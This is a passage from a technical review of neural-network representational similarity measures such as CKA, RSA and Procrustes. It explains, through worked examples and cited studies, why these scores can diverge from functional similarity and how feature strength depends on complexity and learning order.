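SVCCA can give more misleading scores. At the 90 per cent cut-off, it discards the used feature from every layer in the example, so pair A scores 1 and pair B scores 0.

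### Copies of the same feature

A feature can dominate a score either because one unit carries it strongly or because many units carry it weakly. Nine units that each carry a signal s produce the same Gram matrix as one unit that carries 3s, so the two cases have the same effect on CKA.

CKA and Procrustes can score two networks as different even when both contain the same features and use all of them. Suppose two networks both compute their output from u and v. The first has nine units carrying u and one carrying v, the second has the reverse, and each network's outgoing weights compensate for the copies. Regression gives an R² of 1 because it can reweight the units, but CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22, and the Procrustes cosine is 0.6.

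Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a general result of this sort for RSA in *Contravariance Theory*. They split a network's table of similarities between inputs into a core that reflects the task and a remainder produced by duplication and similar redundancy. The remainder can completely dominate the comparison, making functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. They prove analogous results for linear CKA. Regression can account for duplicates but not for pair B, where the two networks have different unused features and no reweighting can turn one into the other.

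Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, simulated the opposite error, as in pair A. They gave two simulated observers decision signals with a fixed correlation, then added shared fluctuations that were irrelevant to the decision. As these fluctuations grew, they outweighed the task-relevant part of the RSA score, which soon levelled off. A score based only on the decision signals hardly changed. In the same group's comparisons of real image classifiers and monkey visual cortex, however, the two scores tended to rise and fall together, so shared irrelevant activity evidently doesn't dominate RSA in every data set.

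### What a perfect score guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega proved that layers with the same information about the input are functionally similar. Pair A doesn't contradict this proof, because its layers don't hold the same information, even at k = 10, when CKA is within about 1/10,000 of a perfect score. The networks still agree on only half the photographs at that point. A guarantee that holds at a score of 1 may not hold at any lower score.

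Almudévar and Ortega explain the other direction by treating representational similarity as functional similarity for a very demanding task, reconstructing the whole input. Brightness and the direction the animal faces matter as much as the species for that task, so pair B fails. Layers that match well enough for a demanding task also match for any simpler task derived from it, but the reverse does not hold.

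They tested this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks, fitting a layer to connect one network to the other and measuring how much accuracy remained. The connected networks almost always kept their accuracy when representational similarity was close to 1, and often kept it when similarity was low, as in pair B. The first result is little evidence about pair A, because every comparison was between networks trained on the same data set, whereas the networks in pair A do different tasks.

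### Agreement between decoders

These scores are still worth taking seriously. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed that several of them measure how well linear decoders fitted to the two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. They start from the premise that later layers can readily use anything a linear decoder can recover. If so, two layers that support the same decoders make the same information readily available to later layers.

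To see how the result arises, label each photograph +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and call the list of labels z. This is the target. Now fit a linear decoder to each network. For the first network, choose the weights w that maximise

(1/N) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards an output, Xw, that lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the table G determines what it penalises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

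w = (1/N) G⁻¹Xᵀz.

The decoder's output is then Xw = K_X z, where

K_X = (1/N) XG⁻¹Xᵀ.

This is a Gram matrix computed after the penalty has rescaled the layer. Doing the same for the second network gives an output of K_Y z. The agreement between the decoders is the inner product of their outputs:

(K_X z)ᵀ(K_Y z) = zᵀK_X K_Y z = Σᵢⱼ (K_X K_Y)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ.

Now average over many sets of coin tosses. For two different photographs, zᵢzⱼ is as often +1 as −1, so those terms vanish. For a photograph paired with itself, zᵢ² is always 1. Only the diagonal is left, and the average agreement is

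tr(K_X K_Y),

the sum of the diagonal entries of K_X K_Y. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives a score between 0 and 1. The coin is not essential. Any random targets will do if their values have the same variance and are uncorrelated between photographs.

### How the penalty selects the measure

Harvey and colleagues consider penalties of the form

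G = aC + bI,

where C = XᵀX/N is the layer's table of covariances and I is the identity matrix. The number a sets the cost of a strong output, and b sets the cost of large weights. In a brain, the first could stand for the energy spent on firing and the second for the resources needed to maintain strong synapses.

If the penalty applies only to large weights (a = 0), K_X is proportional to the ordinary Gram matrix and the normalised score is linear CKA. If it applies only to strong outputs (a = 1, b = 0), it cancels the differences in variance between directions, and for layers of equal width the score is the mean squared canonical correlation. If a = 1 and b is positive, the decoder is ridge regression, a standard method that discourages large weights, and the score falls between the other two.

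The example shows the role of the penalty in the CKA case, where a = 0 and b = 1. When a decoder is fitted to the layer (u, 3s) with species as the target, the best weight on the first unit is 1 and the output is u. With brightness as the target, the best weight on the second unit is 3. That unit's activity is already 3s, so the output is 9s, nine times as strong as the output for species. When both networks in pair A decode brightness, their agreement therefore counts 9 × 9 = 81, compared with 1 when both networks in pair B decode species. These are the numerators of 81/82 and 1/82.

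With a = 1 and b = 1, the outputs are u/2 and 0.9s, and the normalised scores are 0.76 for pair A and 0.24 for pair B. With b = 0, the outputs are u and s, and both pairs score 0.5. No choice of a and b gives pair B the higher score, because the decoder's response to a direction with variance λ is proportional to λ/(aλ + b), which never falls as λ rises. A strong feature therefore always counts at least as much as a weak one.

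### What Procrustes distance bounds

Procrustes distance is not itself an average over decoders, but Harvey and colleagues proved that it limits how far the decoders can differ. The result is simplest if K_X and K_Y are scaled so that the diagonal of each sums to 1. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two decoders' outputs, and let P be the Procrustes distance between the layers after the same rescaling. Then

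P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

Here R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which measures how many dimensions the difference between the two tables effectively occupies. R is at least 2 under this scaling.

If P is small, the right-hand side is small too, so a close Procrustes match guarantees that the decoders give similar outputs on average. But when R is large, similar outputs don't guarantee a close Procrustes match. Suppose each layer spreads its activity evenly over 100 directions and nothing in one layer correlates with anything in the other. Then P² is 2, its maximum, while D² is 0.02. The decoders' outputs are close because both are close to zero, since neither layer can recover much of a random target.

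This makes Procrustes distance the stricter test of whether two layers differ, but it doesn't correct the comparison in pair A, where P² is 0.2 and D² is again 0.02. In pair B, P² is 1.8 and D² is 1.62.

### Many possible tasks and one actual task

The decoding result gives the scores a clear meaning, but it averages over tasks that networks are not trained to do, with targets as random as coin tosses. With 1,000 photographs, even an unpenalised decoder on a two-unit layer would capture on average only 0.2 per cent of the variance in such a target. The average treats species and brightness equally, except that the decoder's penalty favours whichever is stronger. It does not take into account that a network was trained to recognise species.

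Harvey and colleagues also consider the case where some photographs tend to get similar labels. The average agreement then becomes tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z describes how the labels vary together. They also consider the single target on which the decoders agree most. With the CKA penalty, that target for pair A is brightness, which neither network uses, and for pair B it is species, which both networks use.

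*Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tried more realistic targets. It compared 56 trained and untrained networks using brain scans of a person viewing 1,000 images. The targets were the responses of small volumes of tissue in V4, an area of the visual cortex. The trained networks formed similar clusters under this score and under CKA. The paper suggests that CKA is a reasonable overall measure when the choice of target is unclear.

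That is a fair defence of using CKA on, say, an early visual layer, whose edges and textures could help with recognising objects, outlining them or compressing the image. The defence is weaker for two finished networks with known outputs. If the target in the example is species, the decoders agree perfectly in pair B and not at all in pair A, though the researcher has to supply that target.

Two networks can also support similar decoders while working differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them to specialise in single digits. The ordinary and specialised networks were both about 98.5 per cent accurate, and each kind had an average CKA of 0.976 with the ordinary networks. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8 per cent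 accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2 per cent. The gap is small, but the CKA scores did not reflect it. Bertram and colleagues conclude that such scores describe how well a researcher can read out a population's activity for a given set of inputs, but do not determine how the population is organised internally.

The similarity scores average over many possible decoders, including brightness decoders for pair A, while each network has only the readout it learned in training.

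## How far can representation and function come apart in principle?

Pairs A and B are hand-made examples, and training might never produce anything like them. Braun and colleagues instead choose a network simple enough to solve completely and describe every setting of its weights that performs a task as well as possible. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear activation function, so an input x produces hidden activations h = W₁x and an output W₂h.

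### A change that the readout undoes

If an invertible matrix Q transforms the hidden activations h into Qh, and the readout W₂ is replaced with W₂Q⁻¹, the output stays the same for every input because W₂Q⁻¹Qh = W₂h. But the inner product between two inputs' activations changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. The Gram matrix of these inner products is guaranteed to stay the same only if Q is a rotation or a reflection.

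For example, a layer might be (10u, s), where u is the species and s is the brightness, with readout weights of 0.1 and 0. Dividing the first unit by ten and multiplying the second by ten gives (u, 10s), and readout weights of 1 and 0 restore the output. Both networks output u, but CKA between their layers is 200/10,001, or 0.02, and the Procrustes cosine is 0.20. Both layers encode the same two features, unlike in pair B, where the low score reflected a difference in what the layers encoded. Regression and CCA still give a perfect score.

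Networks with a perfect similarity score can also produce different outputs, as with the rotated pet-sorting layer. For example, applying readout weights of 0 and 0.1 to the same layer (u, 10s) gives brightness instead of species.

### What the hidden layer is free to carry

These changes don't cover all the possibilities, because the inputs usually contain more than the task needs. Braun and colleagues therefore divide the input directions into three groups. Relevant directions affect the output of the best linear map from inputs to targets. Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but don't affect that output. Unobserved directions never vary in the training data.

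Suppose a network receives three numbers for each photograph: the species u, the brightness s and the redness r. It is trained to output u. All the training photographs are black and white, so r is always 0. Species is then relevant, brightness is irrelevant and redness is unobserved.

The hidden layer must encode the species in a form that the readout can recover. It can also encode any amount of brightness, as long as the effects cancel at the output. In the layer (u + s, s, r), the first unit mixes species with brightness, but readout weights of 1, −1 and 0 subtract the brightness and leave u. This works only because the second unit holds a separate copy of the brightness. Training does not constrain redness, so readout weights of 1, −1 and 1, which give u + r, are just as accurate on the training photographs but would fail on a reddish one.

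### Four families of solution

Braun and colleagues call any setting of the weights with the lowest possible training error a general linear solution. They pick out three families of these solutions, each of which also minimises a second quantity. Least-squares solutions minimise the sum of the squared entries of the overall map W₂W₁. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum of the squared hidden activations on the training inputs plus the sum of the squared readout weights. Minimum weight-norm solutions minimise the sum of the squared weights in both layers.

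| Family | Irrelevant inputs | Unobserved inputs | Gram matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | May enter the hidden layer if the readout cancels them | May enter the hidden layer and affect the output | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | May enter the hidden layer if the readout cancels them | May enter the hidden layer but not affect the output | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Stay out of the hidden layer | May enter the hidden layer and affect the output | Unique |
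| Minimum weight-norm | Stay out of the hidden layer | Stay out of the hidden layer | Unique |

To show how much freedom the first two families allow, Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found a solution whose table of hidden activations, viewed as an image, shows an elephant. The network still places every item correctly, but its Gram matrix bears no relation to the hierarchy. This is easy with 16 hidden units for 16 items, because some readout can recover the targets from any invertible 16-by-16 table of activations. With many more inputs than units, the choice of activations is more limited, because the hidden layer of a linear network must be a linear function of the input.

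In the two minimum-norm families, the hidden layers of two solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the training data determine the Gram matrix. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic. Their formula for minimum representation-norm solutions implies that the Gram matrix of the network's outputs is the hidden layer's Gram matrix multiplied by itself. If two networks of this kind have a CKA of 1 on their training inputs, their outputs must have the same geometry, apart from scale. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the Gram matrix also depends on how similar the inputs are. In the hierarchy task, it reflects both the hierarchy and the random codes that stand for the items.

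The networks in pairs A and B belong to the least-squares family. Their overall maps are as small as possible, but the networks are not minimum-norm solutions, which would omit the second unit.

Braun and colleagues also changed networks at random within each family, keeping the training error at its minimum, and compared them along the way. RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed steady, though a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function did not match perfectly.

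Regression scores depended more on whether the layers were task-agnostic or task-specific than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic layers predicted other layers well, while task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones badly because task-specific layers have fewer dimensions. The size of these scores means little because each task had only four training examples and the researchers computed R² on the examples used for the fit. But the asymmetry would remain with more data, because a layer cannot linearly predict features it does not contain.

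### Why a network might drop unused features

Performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs both depend only on the overall map W₂W₁, which the two layers can produce in many ways, so neither favours the task-specific families. Noise ξ in the input adds W₂W₁ξ to the output, so the expected error from noise grows with the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. Least-squares solutions make this sum as small as possible and still leave the hidden geometry almost unconstrained.

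Noise in the weights has a different effect because it acts on each layer separately. An error E in the readout weights changes the output by Eh, so larger hidden activations h produce larger errors, even along directions the readout is supposed to ignore. For the layer (u, 3s) with readout weights of 1 and 0, an error of variance σ² in each readout weight adds an expected squared error of 10σ², compared with σ² if the layer carried only the species. Errors in W₁ pass through the readout, so their effect grows with the size of W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the total expected squared error is smallest when the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared readout weights is smallest, which is the definition of a minimum representation-norm solution.

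Imprecise weights therefore put pressure on a network to drop the features it does not use. Braun and colleagues suggest that this pressure could explain why brains and artificial networks often arrive at similar representations. They point out that without some such pressure, there is no reason to expect systems with similar functions to have similar representations.

### Nonlinear networks

No complete description of the solutions is available for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. The trained network's Gram matrix grouped the images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set.

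That procedure preserves the predicted labels but not necessarily the scores behind them. Braun and colleagues therefore also made four changes that keep the output exactly the same on the training images:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant
- adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
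- changing the incoming weights along unobserved input directions.

With almost no noise, none of these changes increased the error on test images. Input noise harmed only the networks with changes along unobserved directions. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds of network, though it harmed those with duplication less because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. These results match the linear theory. They also show that a working digit classifier can contain exactly the kind of unused units found in pair A, at least when a researcher inserts them.

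### Which solution training finds

Even when many solutions exist, training can be more likely to reach some than others. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study linear networks with any number of layers, using a standard approximation of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. In this approximation, training favours solutions where the error has a small gradient with respect to the weights.

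This preference selects a particular Q. Scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it shrinks one part of the squared gradient and enlarges another, and the total has a single minimum. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the resulting networks have the same Gram matrix, apart from scale, at every pair of layers, even if the networks differ in width and depth and their inputs are different invertible linear transformations of the same data. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports this outcome in an experiment with two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of digits. A small gradient means that small changes to the weights barely affect the error, so the mechanism resembles Braun and colleagues' robustness to weight noise.

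The result is fragile, however. Ziyin and Chuang show that it fails if training proceeds in infinitely small steps, because the solution then depends on the initial weights. It also fails if the two networks learn differently transformed targets, or if they receive differently transformed inputs and are trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The weight decay failure fits Braun and colleagues' finding that the geometry of minimum weight-norm solutions depends partly on the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang note that CKA between real models in tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis is about 0.2, far below the perfect score in their theory.

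### What matching outputs reveal about the last layer

Identical outputs can determine the last hidden layer up to a linear transformation, but only under strict conditions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that give each label a vector of readout weights and turn the resulting scores into probabilities. Most classifiers and language models work this way. Suppose that two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, and that both the activations and the differences between label vectors span the activation space. Then some invertible linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's.

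The spanning condition rules out a null space, so the layer cannot contain a feature that the output doesn't use. Language models can meet this condition because they have tens of thousands of possible outputs (word fragments), far more than the number of units in the layer. A ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last layer cannot meet it because it has too few outputs. Even when the condition holds, only measures that are unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, such as CCA, are sure to give a perfect score.

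Models whose output probabilities are almost, but not exactly, identical can still have very dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that assign nearly all probability to the same label for each input but arrange the labels differently in activation space. As they lengthen the label vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations stays at about 0.001. The models differ mainly in how they rank the unlikely labels, which hardly affects the divergence.

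Their experiment with trained networks is less conclusive. Two classifiers of everyday images, each with only two units in the last layer, had almost the same test error but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. But the two models' predictions differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1.

Similarity between two models' outputs, if measured strictly enough, limits how much their last-layer representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for a distance based on log-probabilities, which gives unlikely labels more influence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs, but matching the probabilities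 in the usual way does little to ensure that the two models' representations are similar.

### Comparing information instead of geometry

Braun and colleagues' results seem to contradict the guarantee from Almudévar and Ortega that representational similarity implies functional similarity. The guarantee rests on conditional mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another when a third is already known. For two layers Z₁ and Z₂ and a task Y, functional similarity means that

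I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y, which makes reconstruction the task.

The guarantee holds because every task with a definite answer is a coarser version of reconstruction. If two layers are functionally similar for identifying an animal's breed, an ideal readout gives each breed the same probability from either layer. The probability that the animal is a dog is the sum of the probabilities of all the dog breeds, so it is also the same from either layer.

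Almudévar and Ortega tested this on networks trained to sort images into 100 classes, which also form 20 broader groups. They left the trained layers unchanged and measured functional similarity by stitching. With rare exceptions, pairs of layers scored at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes.

Their definition also implies that stitching should work in both directions. If one layer distinguishes breeds and the other only species, the first has all the information the second provides, but the second lacks the information needed to classify breeds. In their experiments, stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other, so they use the lower of the two results as the score.

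They also state that perfect stitching in both directions is equivalent to functional similarity, but this doesn't hold in general. Suppose two layers each identify the species correctly on 90 per cent of photographs and make their mistakes independently. Each can replace the other without loss of accuracy, so stitching succeeds both ways. But the two layers together give more information about the species than either one alone, so the conditional mutual information is not zero. The proof wrongly assumes that equally accurate layers carry the same information. Two-way stitching is therefore necessary for functional similarity in their sense, given a flexible enough connecting map, but not sufficient. The guarantee that representational similarity implies functional similarity does not rely on this step.

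Almudévar and Ortega also define a version based on usable information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of readouts or connecting maps can extract. For representational similarity, they compute R² in each direction using only maps from that family, and again take the lower value as the score.

In fully connected networks, with rotation and uniform scaling allowed, this score explained 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 91 per cent in RSA, but only 65 per cent in SVCCA. CKA is evidently a good proxy for how well rotation and scaling can map one layer onto another.

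### Why the two analyses do not conflict

Braun and colleagues compare networks by the geometry of their representations and by their actual outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega's theorem is about the information in representations and assumes ideal readouts. The layers (10u, s) and (u, 10s) are dissimilar by CKA, but each can be computed from the other, so they hold the same information and satisfy the theorem's condition. The elephant layer also holds the same information about the 16 items as any other layer that distinguishes all of them.

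The opposite case is also consistent with both analyses. If two networks share a hidden layer but one outputs the species and the other outputs the brightness, they differ functionally under Braun and colleagues' analysis but not under Almudévar and Ortega's.

An invertible change to a hidden layer's representation can alter its geometry almost without limit while preserving both the information and the output. To produce the same output, the layer only has to keep whatever the output depends on, in a form that the later layers can use.

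### Computing on encrypted activity

A system can compute on data in a form that looks nothing like the original. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Representation biases* with homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the result of the same step in the ordinary computation.

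A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 1,001. Adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 1,001 to a bit (0 or 1) encrypts it. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 57 × 1,001, or 57,064, and a 0 might become 0 + 10 + 24 × 1,001, or 24,034. Dividing by 1,001 decrypts a number, because an odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0. The sum of the two encrypted numbers is 81,098, which leaves a remainder of 17 and so decrypts to 1, meaning that exactly one of the bits was 1. Their product leaves a remainder of 70 and so decrypts to 0, meaning that the bits were not both 1. Any logical calculation can be built from these two operations, as long as adding and multiplying the remainders in the same way gives results below 1,001. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and more elaborate methods.

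Encrypting the same bit twice with different random numbers gives completely different results, so two inputs with the same content look no more alike than two with different content. A Gram matrix of the encrypted activity would therefore reveal almost nothing about the computation, and a linear decoder would recover almost nothing from the activity. All the information is still present, but using it requires the secret key.

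Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with features that have no simple format in its activity. They point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think this may be a clue to one of the practical constraints that push brains and trained networks towards simpler, more similar representations.

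## Which features do trained networks represent strongly, and does strength follow use?

Networks trained in the ordinary way keep features they don't use, usually in weakened form. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with computer-drawn objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three properties, which made the other two irrelevant. They then froze each network and fitted linear decoders for all three properties to its upper layers.

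Training made the feature relevant to the task easier to decode, unless a decoder could already recover it perfectly. It made irrelevant features harder to decode, but the decoders still beat the one-in-seven accuracy of guessing. A decoder could recover colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer even while the weights were still random. An irrelevant feature in a trained layer may therefore come from the input, passed along by the random starting weights and only partly removed by training, rather than being learned. The partial removal fits Braun and colleagues' argument that noise in the weights pushes networks to drop unused features, although Hermann and Lampinen did not test that cause.

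They also trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The label depended, with some randomness, on two features, one easy and one hard. A linear readout could compute the easy feature from the inputs. The hard feature was whether exactly one of two particular inputs was 1. Even when a feature was unrelated to the label, a decoder could recover one of its inputs from the last hidden layer with about 80 per cent accuracy. When the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 90 per cent, the networks still relied more on the easy one.

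### An easy feature and a hard one, learned equally well

In that experiment the two features competed to predict a single label, so a network might represent one weakly just because it relied on it less. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by giving each feature its own output. Their basic network had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and received a string of zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a single input, which is easy. The other had to indicate whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones, which is hard because each of those inputs is useless for predicting the answer without the other three. The remaining inputs were random noise.

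The researchers trained ten such networks from different random starts on 4,096 examples each. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end of training they got both right on every new example. The researchers measured each feature's variance share in the last hidden layer by predicting the units' activations from the feature's value. In *Representation biases*, their later account of this work, Lampinen and colleagues reported that the easy feature's share was over 50 per cent and the hard feature's was about 5 per cent.

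The network represented the hard feature weakly but used it fully. To test this, the researchers took the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other feature. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one.

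Keeping only the layer's strongest directions would have lost the hard feature. When the researchers kept just the top two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Weighting every direction equally would not help, because at least 62 of the layer's 64 dimensions lie in the null space of the readout and so have no effect on its output.

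### What the imbalance does to comparisons

Because CKA weights strong directions more heavily, this imbalance can determine which networks appear similar. Suppose a network trained on both tasks has a layer containing only the two features, with ten times as much variance for the easy one. Compare it with two other networks, one whose layer contains only the easy feature and one whose layer contains only the hard feature. The two-task network shares one function with each, but its CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with the first and 1/√101, or 0.10, with the second.

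The same pattern appears in real layers, which also contain other things. Hermann and Lampinen found it first, with five networks per condition. By both RSA and CKA, networks trained to report both features closely resembled those that had learned to rely on the easy one. *Representation biases* used RSA on five networks for each combination of tasks. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard task. The networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to one another.

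Lampinen and colleagues also compared networks trained on either several easy tasks or several hard ones. Networks trained on the hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on exactly the same hard tasks. The results were similar with cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of each activation vector, in place of Euclidean distance.

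Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a ceiling, the best score they could expect from a model. In the last comparison, the networks trained on easy tasks could not do the hard tasks, but they would have beaten a ceiling set this way, because they matched the hard-task networks better than those networks matched each other.

In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, where each network was trained to report only one property, pairs of networks trained on the same property did have higher RSA scores than pairs trained on different ones. The size of the scores is hard to interpret, though, because pairs of untrained networks averaged 0.62, the same as pairs trained on shape and higher than pairs trained on texture, which averaged 0.41.

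### Why some features take up more variance

A feature's strength depends partly on when the network learns it. Features learned early tend to end up stronger, and networks learn easy features early. In the basic experiment, the easy feature also kept gaining variance long after the network had learned it, and gained it fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature.

How common a feature is also affects how strongly networks represent it. Lampinen and colleagues trained 32 networks to report two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in half the examples and the other in a tenth. In both pairs, the rarer feature took up less variance, even though the networks reported all four perfectly. The researchers point out that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier. But part of the gap is arithmetic, because a feature present in a fraction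 p of the inputs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. If a network separated "present" from "absent" by the same distance for both, the rare feature would still have only 36 per cent as much variance.

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a feature's position in the output sequence affects how strongly the network represents it. The researchers trained transformers on 128 data sets to read a string of letters and report eight features of it one after another, in random order. Features reported earlier generally took up more variance in the last layer before the output. In another experiment, with English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, took up more variance than features with two, such as whether that noun was plural.

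The remaining cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. Two small networks can compute XOR with different pairs of hidden units.

| x, y | Network 1: "both on", "at least one on" | Network 2: "only x on", "only y on" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
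| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network 1's readout subtracts its first unit from its second, and network 2's readout adds its units. Both outputs equal XOR. Network 1's layer also encodes x + y, the number of inputs that are on, while network 2's also encodes x − y, which identifies the one that is on. Neither readout uses this extra content, which has twice the variance of XOR in each layer. The CKA between the two layers is 0.2, and the mean canonical correlation is 0.5. RSA, using Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation, gives −0.79. This is the same case as pair B, except that the unused content is a by-product of computing XOR.

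No transformation can turn either layer into the other, because network 1's layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and network 2's has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide layer probably contains units of both kinds, which would explain why real networks that compute XOR still have positive similarity scores with each other.

### Reversing the training order

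To see how much of the gap came from learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to master the hard feature before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed but did not close. The hard feature had more variance at first, but the easy one quickly overtook it after being added.

They then measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the four hard inputs, rather than by the right answer alone. This allows for different ways of computing the hard feature, because it captures any function of those inputs, including intermediate steps like the ones in the XOR example. The gap was still large when the networks had learned both features together, but it disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard inputs explained slightly more variance.

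Together, learning order and the variety of solutions therefore explain the gap. But the broader measure also counts by-products like x + y, so it shows which features account for the variance but not whether the readout uses them. It also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter and how, which is rarely possible for a large network or a brain.

There is also no simple rule for predicting which features will be strong. Simple convolutional networks trained to report colour, texture and shape represented colour most strongly, as expected, since it was the easiest. ResNets, which add connections that skip over layers, represented shape more strongly, even though they too learned colour first. Adding other objects to the images reversed this result. In the simple networks, combining some training methods with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, removed or slightly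 reversed the bias towards easy features by the end of training. A correction that assumed easy features are always too strong would therefore make some comparisons worse.

### Is it a bias or real structure?

"Bias" is arguably the wrong word, since the differences in strength have real causes and effects. It takes a larger disturbance to change the network's answer about a strong feature. Strong features also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A measure that gives strong features more weight might therefore be a reasonable guide to what a network would learn next.

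In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this. They also point out that two-task and easy-only networks look similar because some of their computations are the same. They answer that people who treat variance as a sign of importance will draw biased conclusions from the differences, whatever those differences are called. This is convincing for questions about what a network does now. In the basic experiment, each feature fully determines one output, so the easy one does not matter ten times as much to the network's behaviour. The high score between the two-task and easy-only networks reflects a function they share, but it does not show that they share everything important.

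However, the experiments made the features equally important by design. In a network trained for one practical task, some features matter more than others, and the network could represent those most strongly.

### Larger networks

There is some support for this in a larger image classifier. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They rated a feature as simple if linear decoders could recover it from early layers, and as important if it contributed a lot, on average, to the class scores. Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. They also tended to be less important by the end of training, though not after the first pass through the data. If simple features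 are the strong ones in this network, strength would be a rough guide to use. But Fel and colleagues compared importance with complexity, not with variance share, and some complex features still contributed to the network's decisions.

How often facts appear in the training text affects how language models represent them. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer, then tested whether edits based on the map changed the model's answer as intended. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, the maps worked consistently once the pairs in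 a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. These results concern the format of the information, not its variance, but they suggest that linear similarity measures will pick up common facts more reliably than rare ones.

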